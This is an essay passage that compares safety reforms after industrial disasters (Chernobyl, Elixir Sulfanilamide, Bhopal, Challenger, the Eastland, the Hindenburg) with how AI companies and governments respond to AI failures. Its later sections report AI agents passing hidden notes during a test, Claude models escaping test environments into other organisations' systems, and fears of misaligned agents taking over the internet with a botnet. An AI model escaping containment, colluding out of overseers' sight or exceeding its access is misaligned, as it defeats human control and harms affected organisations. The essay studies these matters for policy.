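The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. The authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people, and thousands of people later developed thyroid cancer. No general treaty then required a country to warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later.

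The two conventions that governments adopted that September, on early warning and emergency help, dealt with this gap. The negotiators had a starting point, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

In 1989 nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's system of inspections by colleagues from other plants. But WANO was not backed by a single regulator with the power to close any member's plant. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety committed governments to follow general safety principles and review one another's reports, but it set no penalties for governments that fell short.

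Nobody has a before-and-after measure of what these agreements achieved. The change most likely to prevent a repeat was that Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same design to make them more stable and faster to shut down. None has exploded since. These modifications dealt with one dangerous design and wouldn't have helped at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami led to three meltdowns in 2011 even though the plant's owner belonged to WANO.

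Chernobyl did far more harm than Three Mile Island, but the smaller accident led to closer supervision of how people ran reactors. American utilities already answered to one regulator, and they could all lose their business over one company's accident. The governments that met after Chernobyl quickly agreed to warn one another of accidents, but they weren't willing to let outsiders decide whether their reactors should run.

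### Drug laws that Congress had already drafted

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that cured dangerous infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was safe. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The drug law of 1906 allowed companies to sell untested medicines, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

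A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since 1933. FDA staff had campaigned for it with an exhibition of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". Women's organisations provided much of the public support. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), Congress had settled most of its arguments over the bill by 1937, but progress had stalled. Roosevelt signed the bill in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths.

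The disaster sped up the bill and also changed it. The FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* says the public outcry reshaped the provisions on drugs. Most importantly, companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The campaign also mattered. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) says the law might not have passed without public support.

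The United States has had no similar mass poisoning from diethylene glycol since, but other countries have. Contaminated medicines killed dozens of children in Haiti in 1995–96 and about 70 in the Gambia in 2022. American drug companies also had better laboratories and suppliers, so the law was not the only reason for the difference.

Thalidomide was a better test of the 1938 law. Doctors in West Germany and many other countries gave this sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and around 10,000 babies worldwide had severe defects, often shortened arms and legs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. About 17 American children had defects linked to it, compared with several thousand in West Germany, which had less than a third of the US population. Kelsey's persistence was crucial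 because the 1938 law allowed a drug to go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time.

When the thalidomide story reached the American public in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress. His first concern had been high prices. The bill would have forced companies to share some patents and prove that their drugs worked, but a Senate committee had removed much of it. Within three months of the news, Congress unanimously passed a stronger bill than the committee's version.

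The final law required proof that drugs worked and ended automatic approval. It also required researchers to get consent from patients in most drug trials, because the manufacturer had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to test on patients, many of whom didn't know it was experimental. The law left out the patent provisions that had been the point of Kefauver's campaign.

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that drugs worked wouldn't have stopped it. Congress used the scandal over its safety to pass a rule that mainly dealt with ineffective medicines. The rule had a large effect on those medicines. Experts reviewed about 3,400 products that companies had introduced under the old law and found that roughly 1,050 didn't work.

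The effect on safety is less clear. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Other researchers replied that the number of new drugs had also fallen in countries without such a law.

### Steamboat boilers

One disaster isn't always enough to make an industry safer. A federal count listed 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. Captains raced one another and ran their boilers at high pressure, and for two decades no federal law required anyone to inspect them.

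In 1830 the federal government funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, where scientists burst boilers on purpose to find out why they failed. By 1837 they had identified the main causes, including too little water, weak metal and faulty safety valves, and had proposed a law. In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

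The law was weak, and explosions continued. It required every boiler to be inspected twice a year but didn't specify a test or a pressure limit. It also required owners to hire skilled engineers but didn't define "skilled". Owners paid the inspectors for each certificate, so a strict inspector risked losing business, much as a strict garage did in New York's emissions tests.

After several more disasters killed hundreds of people in 1852, Congress passed a much stronger law. It created a service of salaried federal inspectors, who tested each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times the pressure allowed in use. They used cold water because a boiler full of steam explodes when it fails, while one full of cold water leaks. The inspectors also licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke their licences.

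Historians' figures suggest that deaths from explosions fell by about 80% over the next several years. Better boilers may account for some of this, as may railways, which drew passengers away from steamboats. The law at first covered only passenger boats, and it depended on people obeying it. In 1865 the captain of the Sultana had a leaking boiler patched in a hurry because he feared losing his passengers to another boat. The ship exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them soldiers on their way home from prison camps.

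The Franklin Institute had published the essentials about boilers 15 years before the 1852 law, so the law didn't depend on any new discovery. By then Congress had seen its 1838 law fail, and more deaths had overcome the objection that government shouldn't interfere with private property.

### What existed before each disaster

The table separates what people already had from what they added afterwards.

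| Disaster | Already in place | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A regulator able to close plants, and shared liability | INPO, better training and more inspections |
| Chernobyl | An international agency with draft guidelines, and INPO as a model | A duty to warn other countries, and WANO |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | The FDA and a bill five years in the making | Proof of safety before sale |
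| Thalidomide | Safety reviews and Kefauver's weakened bill | Proof that drugs work, and rules for trials |
| Steamboat explosions of 1852 | Research on boilers, and a failed law | Salaried inspectors, pressure tests and licences |

In every case, people understood the physical cause well enough to know what to change, and often somebody had understood it before the disaster. The new rules also covered nearly all the competitors.

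The most successful reforms also had in common that someone with no stake in sales or schedules could stop an unsafe product. The NRC could already close a reactor in 1979. The FDA gained the power to refuse a new drug only because of the elixir, and steamboat inspectors had no effective power to keep a passenger boat in port until their second law, in 1852.

The US Navy quickly created this kind of independence after a disaster. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board after a pipe joint failed. Within 54 days the Navy had set up a safety programme, SUBSAFE, under which the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only designs that a separate technical authority has approved. The Navy had lost three submarines to accidents since 1946, about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about eight more by 2010, but it lost only one, the Scorpion in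 1968, which had not yet been through the full programme. Submarines were also improving for other reasons, and the Navy had no commercial rival.

INPO would be harder to copy in an industry where companies have more secrets to protect from each other. The oil spill commission recommended a similar body for drilling, but the head of the federal drilling regulator warned that inspections might reveal confidential technology to competitors. Frontier AI developers would have an even stronger objection, because an inspector on loan from a rival could learn how a company trains its models. An AI inspectorate could use permanent inspectors instead, as INPO partly does. INPO pays its staff about as much as the industry does so that it can hire people who understand the plants, and an AI inspectorate would probably have to match AI industry salaries, which are much higher.

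## Disasters after which reform failed, faded or missed its target

The American chemical industry also wrote its own safety rules after a disaster, but it gave nobody the power to stop an unsafe plant. Other industries made stricter changes, but these either didn't last or fixed one danger while adding to another. After some disasters, people abandoned the technology altogether, which could do more harm than the accident.

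### Bhopal and a code without penalties

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction sent a cloud of poisonous gas over the city, killing thousands of people. Some estimates of the eventual death toll reach 20,000. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company.

The leak hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Its US trade association responded with Responsible Care, which members ratified in October 1989. The programme required members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much.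 Each company graded its own progress once a year, and nobody outside had to check the grades. A decade later the association had not expelled any member for ignoring the codes.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that Congress had created in 1986 partly because of Bhopal. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants.

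King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity. US law sets a threshold above which a company must report a spill, from one pound for the most dangerous chemicals to 5,000 pounds for mild ones. They divided emissions by this threshold, so 100 pounds of a chemical with a one-pound threshold count as 100, while 100 pounds of isopropyl alcohol count as 0.02. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a company as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to the predictions from one year to the next.

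Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that members improved no faster. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990 than before, but members didn't speed up.

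King and Lenox think some companies joined to look responsible without doing the work. If careful and careless companies follow the same code on paper, outsiders can't easily tell them apart, which benefits the careless ones most. But members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Emissions are a different measure from accidents, but the 2013 estimate that the code more than halved accidents is fragile. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had serious accidents more often than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only in a statistical model that adjusts for the kinds of company that chose to join. According to the model, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without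 the code, almost four times the rate at other companies' plants, and the code cut this to 1.32.

The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the model showed no clear effect on fatal accidents. When the researchers instead compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants rather than 2.99. The code may well have prevented some accidents, but probably fewer than the larger figure implies.

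Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason the code would do more about accidents than pollution. Accidents cost a company money in lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them just by paying more attention. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment and may earn the company nothing. In a companion study, they estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants. A voluntary code seems to help most where companies already have a reason to be careful.

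The industry later tightened the programme. An industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 members also needed certification from outside auditors. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018). Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found no clear effect on emissions either (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019).

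Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, checking alone may not be enough, as King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. American nuclear operators had a regulator that could close their plants.

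Bhopal led to stricter American laws on chemical plants, which came to cover most of the industry's voluntary code, Responsible Care. According to Quality Digest, 87% of the code went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

### Challenger, Columbia and the return of old habits

NASA made much larger changes after it lost the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hot gas leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but NASA kept flying while they worked on a better joint.

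NASA had promised routine access to space and was trying to launch more often. This left less time for training, and spare parts were so scarce that staff took them from one shuttle to launch another. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because the forecast was colder than for any earlier flight. NASA's booster manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then voted, without the engineers, to approve the launch.

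The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that NASA hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She attributed what happened to the "normalization of deviance", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains as a gradual process in which people come to see abnormal events as normal. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, engineers analysed it and decided that the joint could tolerate it. Similar damage was less alarming the next time because they had seen it before, and slightly worse damage then extended the range they considered acceptable. Each decision looked reasonable because the previous flight had come back safely, much as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments took comfort from near misses.

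NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, moved control of the programme to its headquarters and set up a new safety office there. President Reagan also ended NASA's business of launching private satellites, which removed one reason to fly so often. Recovering from the accident cost about $12 billion, including a new shuttle.

The shuttles then flew 87 missions without a disaster. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, after insulating foam made a hole in its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that several dangerous practices from before Challenger "had returned to NASA", including schedule pressure, a safety programme that failed to raise concerns, and too little concern about equipment that wasn't performing as expected.

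Money was part of the reason. The shuttle programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. NASA handed more responsibility for safety to contractors while cutting the staff who supervised them. It also set a deadline of February 2004 for launching an important part of the International Space Station, and staff worked evenings and weekends to meet it.

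NASA came to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted damage to the O-rings. The design didn't allow for foam to hit the shuttle, but foam hit it so often that NASA came to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA put off the deadline for dealing with the problem until after Columbia's flight. When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers wanted them to prove that they needed the pictures, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand in 1986, to prove that a launch would be unsafe.

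The reforms after Challenger may have made people overconfident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the many changes supported a belief that the system was safe. In its recommendations, the Board also warned that the care people took after Columbia would not last: "that energy will inevitably dissipate over time".

A simple calculation shows how much fading matters. Suppose a reform reduces the yearly hazard $h_0$ by a fraction $r$, and half of the remaining benefit disappears every $T$ years. However long the industry continues, the expected number of accidents the reform prevents is

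$$\int_0^\infty r h_0\,2^{-t/T}\,dt = \frac{r h_0 T}{\ln 2}.$$

If the reform halves the hazard at first and $T$ is five years, it prevents in total about as many accidents as the unreformed industry would have had in 3.6 years. A permanent halving would prevent that many in a little over seven years and would keep preventing accidents after that.

Some of NASA's reforms were never completed, so not everything that went wrong by 2003 was due to reforms fading. The commission on the Challenger accident had recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so its finding that deviance had again become normal isn't independent confirmation of her theory.

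The technical repairs lasted better than the changes in management. The redesigned joint never destroyed a shuttle, and a NASA analysis in 2011 estimated that the chance of losing a shuttle had fallen from about 1 in 10 on the earliest flights to about 1 in 90 on the last ones. The accident record alone can't confirm this drop, because there were only two disasters in 135 flights. If the risk had been the same on every flight, NASA would still have had about a 31% chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25, as it did.

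AI developers could normalise deviance in the same way. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff found agents passing notes through a message board during a test and let the test continue. One such decision isn't evidence of a habit, but a company that sees its agents break the rules hundreds of times without serious harm could easily stop treating violations as a warning.

### The lifeboats on the Eastland

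The Titanic sank in April 1912 with lifeboat places for only about half of those on board, and about 1,500 people died. Governments responded with an ice patrol, rules on keeping a radio watch, and requirements for more lifeboats. The lifeboat requirements may have contributed to another disaster.

The Eastland was a narrow passenger steamer on the Great Lakes. On 24 July 1915 it rolled over beside a dock in Chicago with about 2,500 passengers on board, most of them going to a company picnic, and 844 people died. Earlier that month its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts to the top deck. Lochbaum's *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?* uses this addition as its main example of a safety measure that makes people less safe. Lochbaum thinks the Eastland "very likely would not have capsized" if the Titanic hadn't sunk.

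In *Remembering the Eastland* (2015), Christensen, a retired US Coast Guard captain, agrees that the boats and rafts added weight in the worst place, but blames the ship's design and a long series of changes that nobody checked for stability. The Eastland had nearly capsized in 1904, eight years before the Titanic sank. In the spring of 1915, its owners laid 30 to 60 tons of concrete on two of its decks. The new boats and rafts weighed only 10 to 14 tons, though they were higher up.

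The new American lifeboat law wasn't due to take effect until November 1915. The Eastland's owners added boats early because inspectors had already begun to limit passengers according to a ship's lifeboat space. The extra boats let the ship carry 2,500 passengers, up from 2,000 in 1913. At 140 pounds each, 500 more passengers weigh 35 tons, far more than the boats and rafts, and passengers can also move to one side. The rule may therefore have done more harm by allowing a bigger crowd than by adding weight to the top deck.

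Hilton's *Eastland* (1995) was the first comprehensive history of the disaster. According to one reviewer, Hilton argues that alterations and extra lifeboats together made the ship unstable enough to roll over. That is easier to defend than blaming the lifeboats alone. Nobody measured the ship's stability before the accident, so it is hard to know whether it would have stayed upright without the boats, or with fewer passengers.

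In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive at another steamship company, warned a Senate committee that the lifeboat bill would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one to capsize on the Great Lakes. Shipowners had a financial reason to oppose the bill, which made his warning easier to dismiss. The federal inspectors had no authority to require stability tests, and one of their supervisors admitted that his staff couldn't have done the calculations.

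After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner used one of these doors to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Nobody knows how many hijackings the doors have prevented, so they may still have saved lives overall.

In both cases people tried to prevent the last disaster without asking what else the remedy would change. The Eastland's owners also used the rule to sell more tickets, by adding the lifeboats that inspectors counted. An AI law could go wrong in the same way if it required a particular safety test and let any developer that passed it release a more powerful model.

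The Eastland disaster did eventually lead to a better remedy. Within two weeks, Chicago required stability tests for large passenger steamers. In the first test, workers piled 7,500 sandbags on the upper decks of another ship and moved them to one side to see how far it would lean. In 1917 Congress gave senior inspectors more control over passenger limits. A proposal to have naval architects approve ships' designs took many more years to be adopted.

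### The retreat from nuclear power

The reaction to a disaster can also be too strong. After Chernobyl and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, several countries closed reactors or stopped building them. This reduced the risk of another nuclear accident, but much of the electricity people needed came from fossil fuels instead.

Air pollution from burning coal regularly kills people. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, replacing it with coal would cause more than 170 deaths a year, though modern coal plants with good filters do less harm, and gas plants do much less.

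The largest estimate of the harm comes from the economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang. They found that nuclear plant construction slowed after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies, and that countries burned more fossil fuel as a result. They estimate that the extra pollution caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. If each person who died early lost ten years, that would be about 32 million deaths.

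That total is far above any estimate of the deaths from Chernobyl, but to reach it Makarin and his co-authors have to assume that without the accident, countries would have kept building reactors at something like the earlier pace. That is doubtful for the United States, where utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978. Construction costs had risen, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and the Three Mile Island accident had already hurt the industry. Chernobyl probably made the retreat longer and deeper, but it can't have caused all of it.

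Evidence from Japan covers a shorter period and relies less on such assumptions. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, and electricity prices rose most in the regions that had depended on them. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people in those regions used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

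One study of Japanese cities concluded that shutting down the country's reactors after the Fukushima accident had killed more people, by raising electricity prices, than the accident itself. Radiation from Fukushima has killed very few people, but officials in the prefecture have linked more than 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the study's estimate for the cities applies to the whole country. Fuel prices and a weaker yen also pushed up the cost of electricity, so the shutdown may not explain the whole increase. The estimate also leaves out any accidents that the shutdown prevented. Japan had just learned that a tsunami could overwhelm a plant's defences, so it had good reason to inspect the other plants before restarting them, though not necessarily to keep them all closed for years.

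Germany faced less risk of a tsunami than Japan, but it closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that the closures up to 2017 cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and their pollution killed people. They allowed for the risk of nuclear accidents and found that this risk would have to be much higher than the usual estimates to justify the closures.

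So a disaster can reduce the danger from one industry and still leave people worse off. Whether stopping AI development after an accident would be a similar mistake depends on how likely a much worse accident is. That risk is harder to estimate for frontier AI, which has nothing comparable to nuclear power's decades of operating records.

### The Hindenburg and the end of passenger airships

Wooldridge's warning about a Hindenburg-style disaster draws on the usual account, in which one fire ended the age of the airship. The fire, on 6 May 1937, killed 36 people, but 62 of the 97 on board survived. Most investigators think static electricity ignited leaking hydrogen, the gas that kept the ship in the air.

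Several earlier airship accidents had killed more people:

| Airship | Year | Gas | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R38 (built in Britain for the US Navy) | 1921 | Hydrogen | 44 | Britain suspended airship work for several years |
| Roma (United States) | 1922 | Hydrogen | 34 | American military airships switched to helium |
| Dixmude (France) | 1923 | Hydrogen | About 50 | France gave up large rigid airships |
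| R101 (Britain) | 1930 | Hydrogen | 48 | Britain ended its programme and scrapped its other large airship |
| Akron (United States) | 1933 | Helium | 73 | The US Navy kept flying its sister ship, the Macon |
| Macon (United States) | 1935 | Helium | 2 | The US Navy built no more large rigid airships |
| Hindenburg (Germany) | 1937 | Hydrogen | 36 | Germany stopped carrying passengers |

By 1937 Germany was the only country still carrying passengers in large rigid airships, so the Hindenburg fire ended a decline that had begun years earlier. It became the most famous of these accidents largely because newsreel cameras filmed it and a radio reporter recorded his horrified account. There was no such film of the R101 or Akron accidents. The attention a disaster gets can depend as much on whether cameras and reporters are present as on how many people die.

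The Hindenburg fire ended an active business. The airship had made ten round trips to the United States in 1936, and its owners were building a sister ship. They wanted to fill it with helium, which doesn't burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's supply. After the fire, Congress allowed some exports. Then Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and the US interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to release the gas because Germany might use it for war. The new ship flew with hydrogen but never carried paying passengers, and Germany scrapped it in 1940.

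Helium would have removed the risk of fire, but the airship industry couldn't get it because a foreign government didn't trust Germany. Helium wouldn't have solved every problem. It lifts about 8% less than hydrogen, and the entire loss comes out of what the ship can carry. The Akron, which was filled with helium, still crashed into the sea in a storm.

Aeroplanes would probably have replaced passenger airships anyway. Pan American was already flying passengers across the Pacific in 1936, and it began a passenger service across the Atlantic in June 1939. Its flying boats needed much smaller crews and were faster than the Hindenburg, which usually took two to three days to cross. The outbreak of war that September would also have stopped German flights to America. Without the fire, airships might have carried passengers across the Atlantic for only two more years, although a few successful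 seasons with helium might have attracted more investment.

Aeroplanes had many fatal crashes in the same years, but the industry survived. One reason is that there were thousands of aeroplanes, so engineers could study many failures and improve the next design, and losing one aircraft didn't threaten the industry. When the Hindenburg burned, Germany lost one of its two passenger airships. Aeroplanes were also the fastest way for customers to travel, while airships soon had a faster competitor.

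AI is closer to the aeroplane in both respects. Developers run many copies of their models, and customers have no rival technology that can do the same work. So a single dramatic accident is unlikely to end AI the way the Hindenburg is supposed to have ended the airship. It could still ruin one company or put people off one use, such as self-driving cars, where they can go back to driving themselves.

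## How AI companies and governments have responded to AI failures so far

After each of two serious self-driving car accidents, the company responsible eventually left the business and its rivals carried on. In response to the Hugging Face breach, however, other frontier developers admitted to similar failures, and some of their leaders asked for rules that would slow everyone down.

### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

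On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The employee at the wheel was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

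Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed nine months later on a much smaller scale. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to another company, Aurora. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their tests, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept testing and launched a paid service near Phoenix before the end of 2018.

The Board wanted the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, but NHTSA left these assessments voluntary. In June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, partly because of crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's.

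The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road everywhere. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. NHTSA also used the 2021 reporting order to fine Cruise $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. That was a tiny sum for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the time and money they would need and an increasingly competitive market.

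Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 250,000 a week by April 2025. In June 2025 NHTSA loosened its reporting order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

Neither accident slowed the self-driving industry for long, but passengers probably ended up in safer cars. Waymo's own researchers report that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would on the same roads. The improvement came partly from a more careful company replacing a careless one, which doesn't require other companies to change. That replacement depended on California being able to take away a company's permits, but American developers don't need a permit to train or test a frontier AI model. An accident inside a company's test environment may also have no outside witnesses.

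### What developers did and disclosed after the breach

No regulator ordered the steps OpenAI took after the breach, such as isolating its research agents more strictly and letting outside researchers in. Better isolation makes the same accident less likely, however fast OpenAI works.

Other developers then disclosed failures of their own. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed a testing incident. These companies could have kept quiet and let OpenAI take all the blame, so their disclosures are some evidence of good faith. The disclosures also made it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake, as people had done with Uber and Cruise.

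Many staff wanted more than disclosure. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is also the argument behind the claim that competition will cause a disaster. They asked only for the tools to slow down and didn't say when anyone should use them.

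### Chief executives call for a slower pace

The public debate intensified in September. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress (Amodei, 2026).

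Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the breach had shown him what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

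He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

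Anthropic committed to the first step alone and had begun working with such evaluators by November. These evaluators resemble the inspectors the nuclear regulator bases at every American nuclear site, though those inspectors work for an agency that can shut the plant down. The second step would be a common rule, which Anthropic can't create by itself.

Amodei said he hadn't asked for extra time earlier because models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents, so nobody could have used the time well. Today's models show those dangers, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, too, delay is worthwhile only if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

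*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI division and xAI publicly agreed with him within a day. The main dissenter was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they all use. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

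Altman did accept one delay, saying OpenAI would postpone its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Postponing the offering may protect OpenAI's managers from shareholders who want faster growth, but it doesn't slow the research.

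### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of six companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop AI models, and the sixth was the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino describes it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems in unintended ways
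- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord's written terms are stricter than those of the chemical industry's original code, Responsible Care, under which companies graded themselves, but like that code, it has no penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its text says that laws might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

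The four layers also don't limit how fast a company may develop its models, so developers could cancel part of the benefit by racing faster, as they do in Gan's model. Huang, who had opposed a slowdown, could sign without changing his position.

The AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might create some of the peer pressure that worked on American nuclear operators. But those operators also had an insurer and a regulator to fear, and so far the AI companies have neither.

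### Bills that stalled in the Senate

One of several Senate proposals was a draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September, bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

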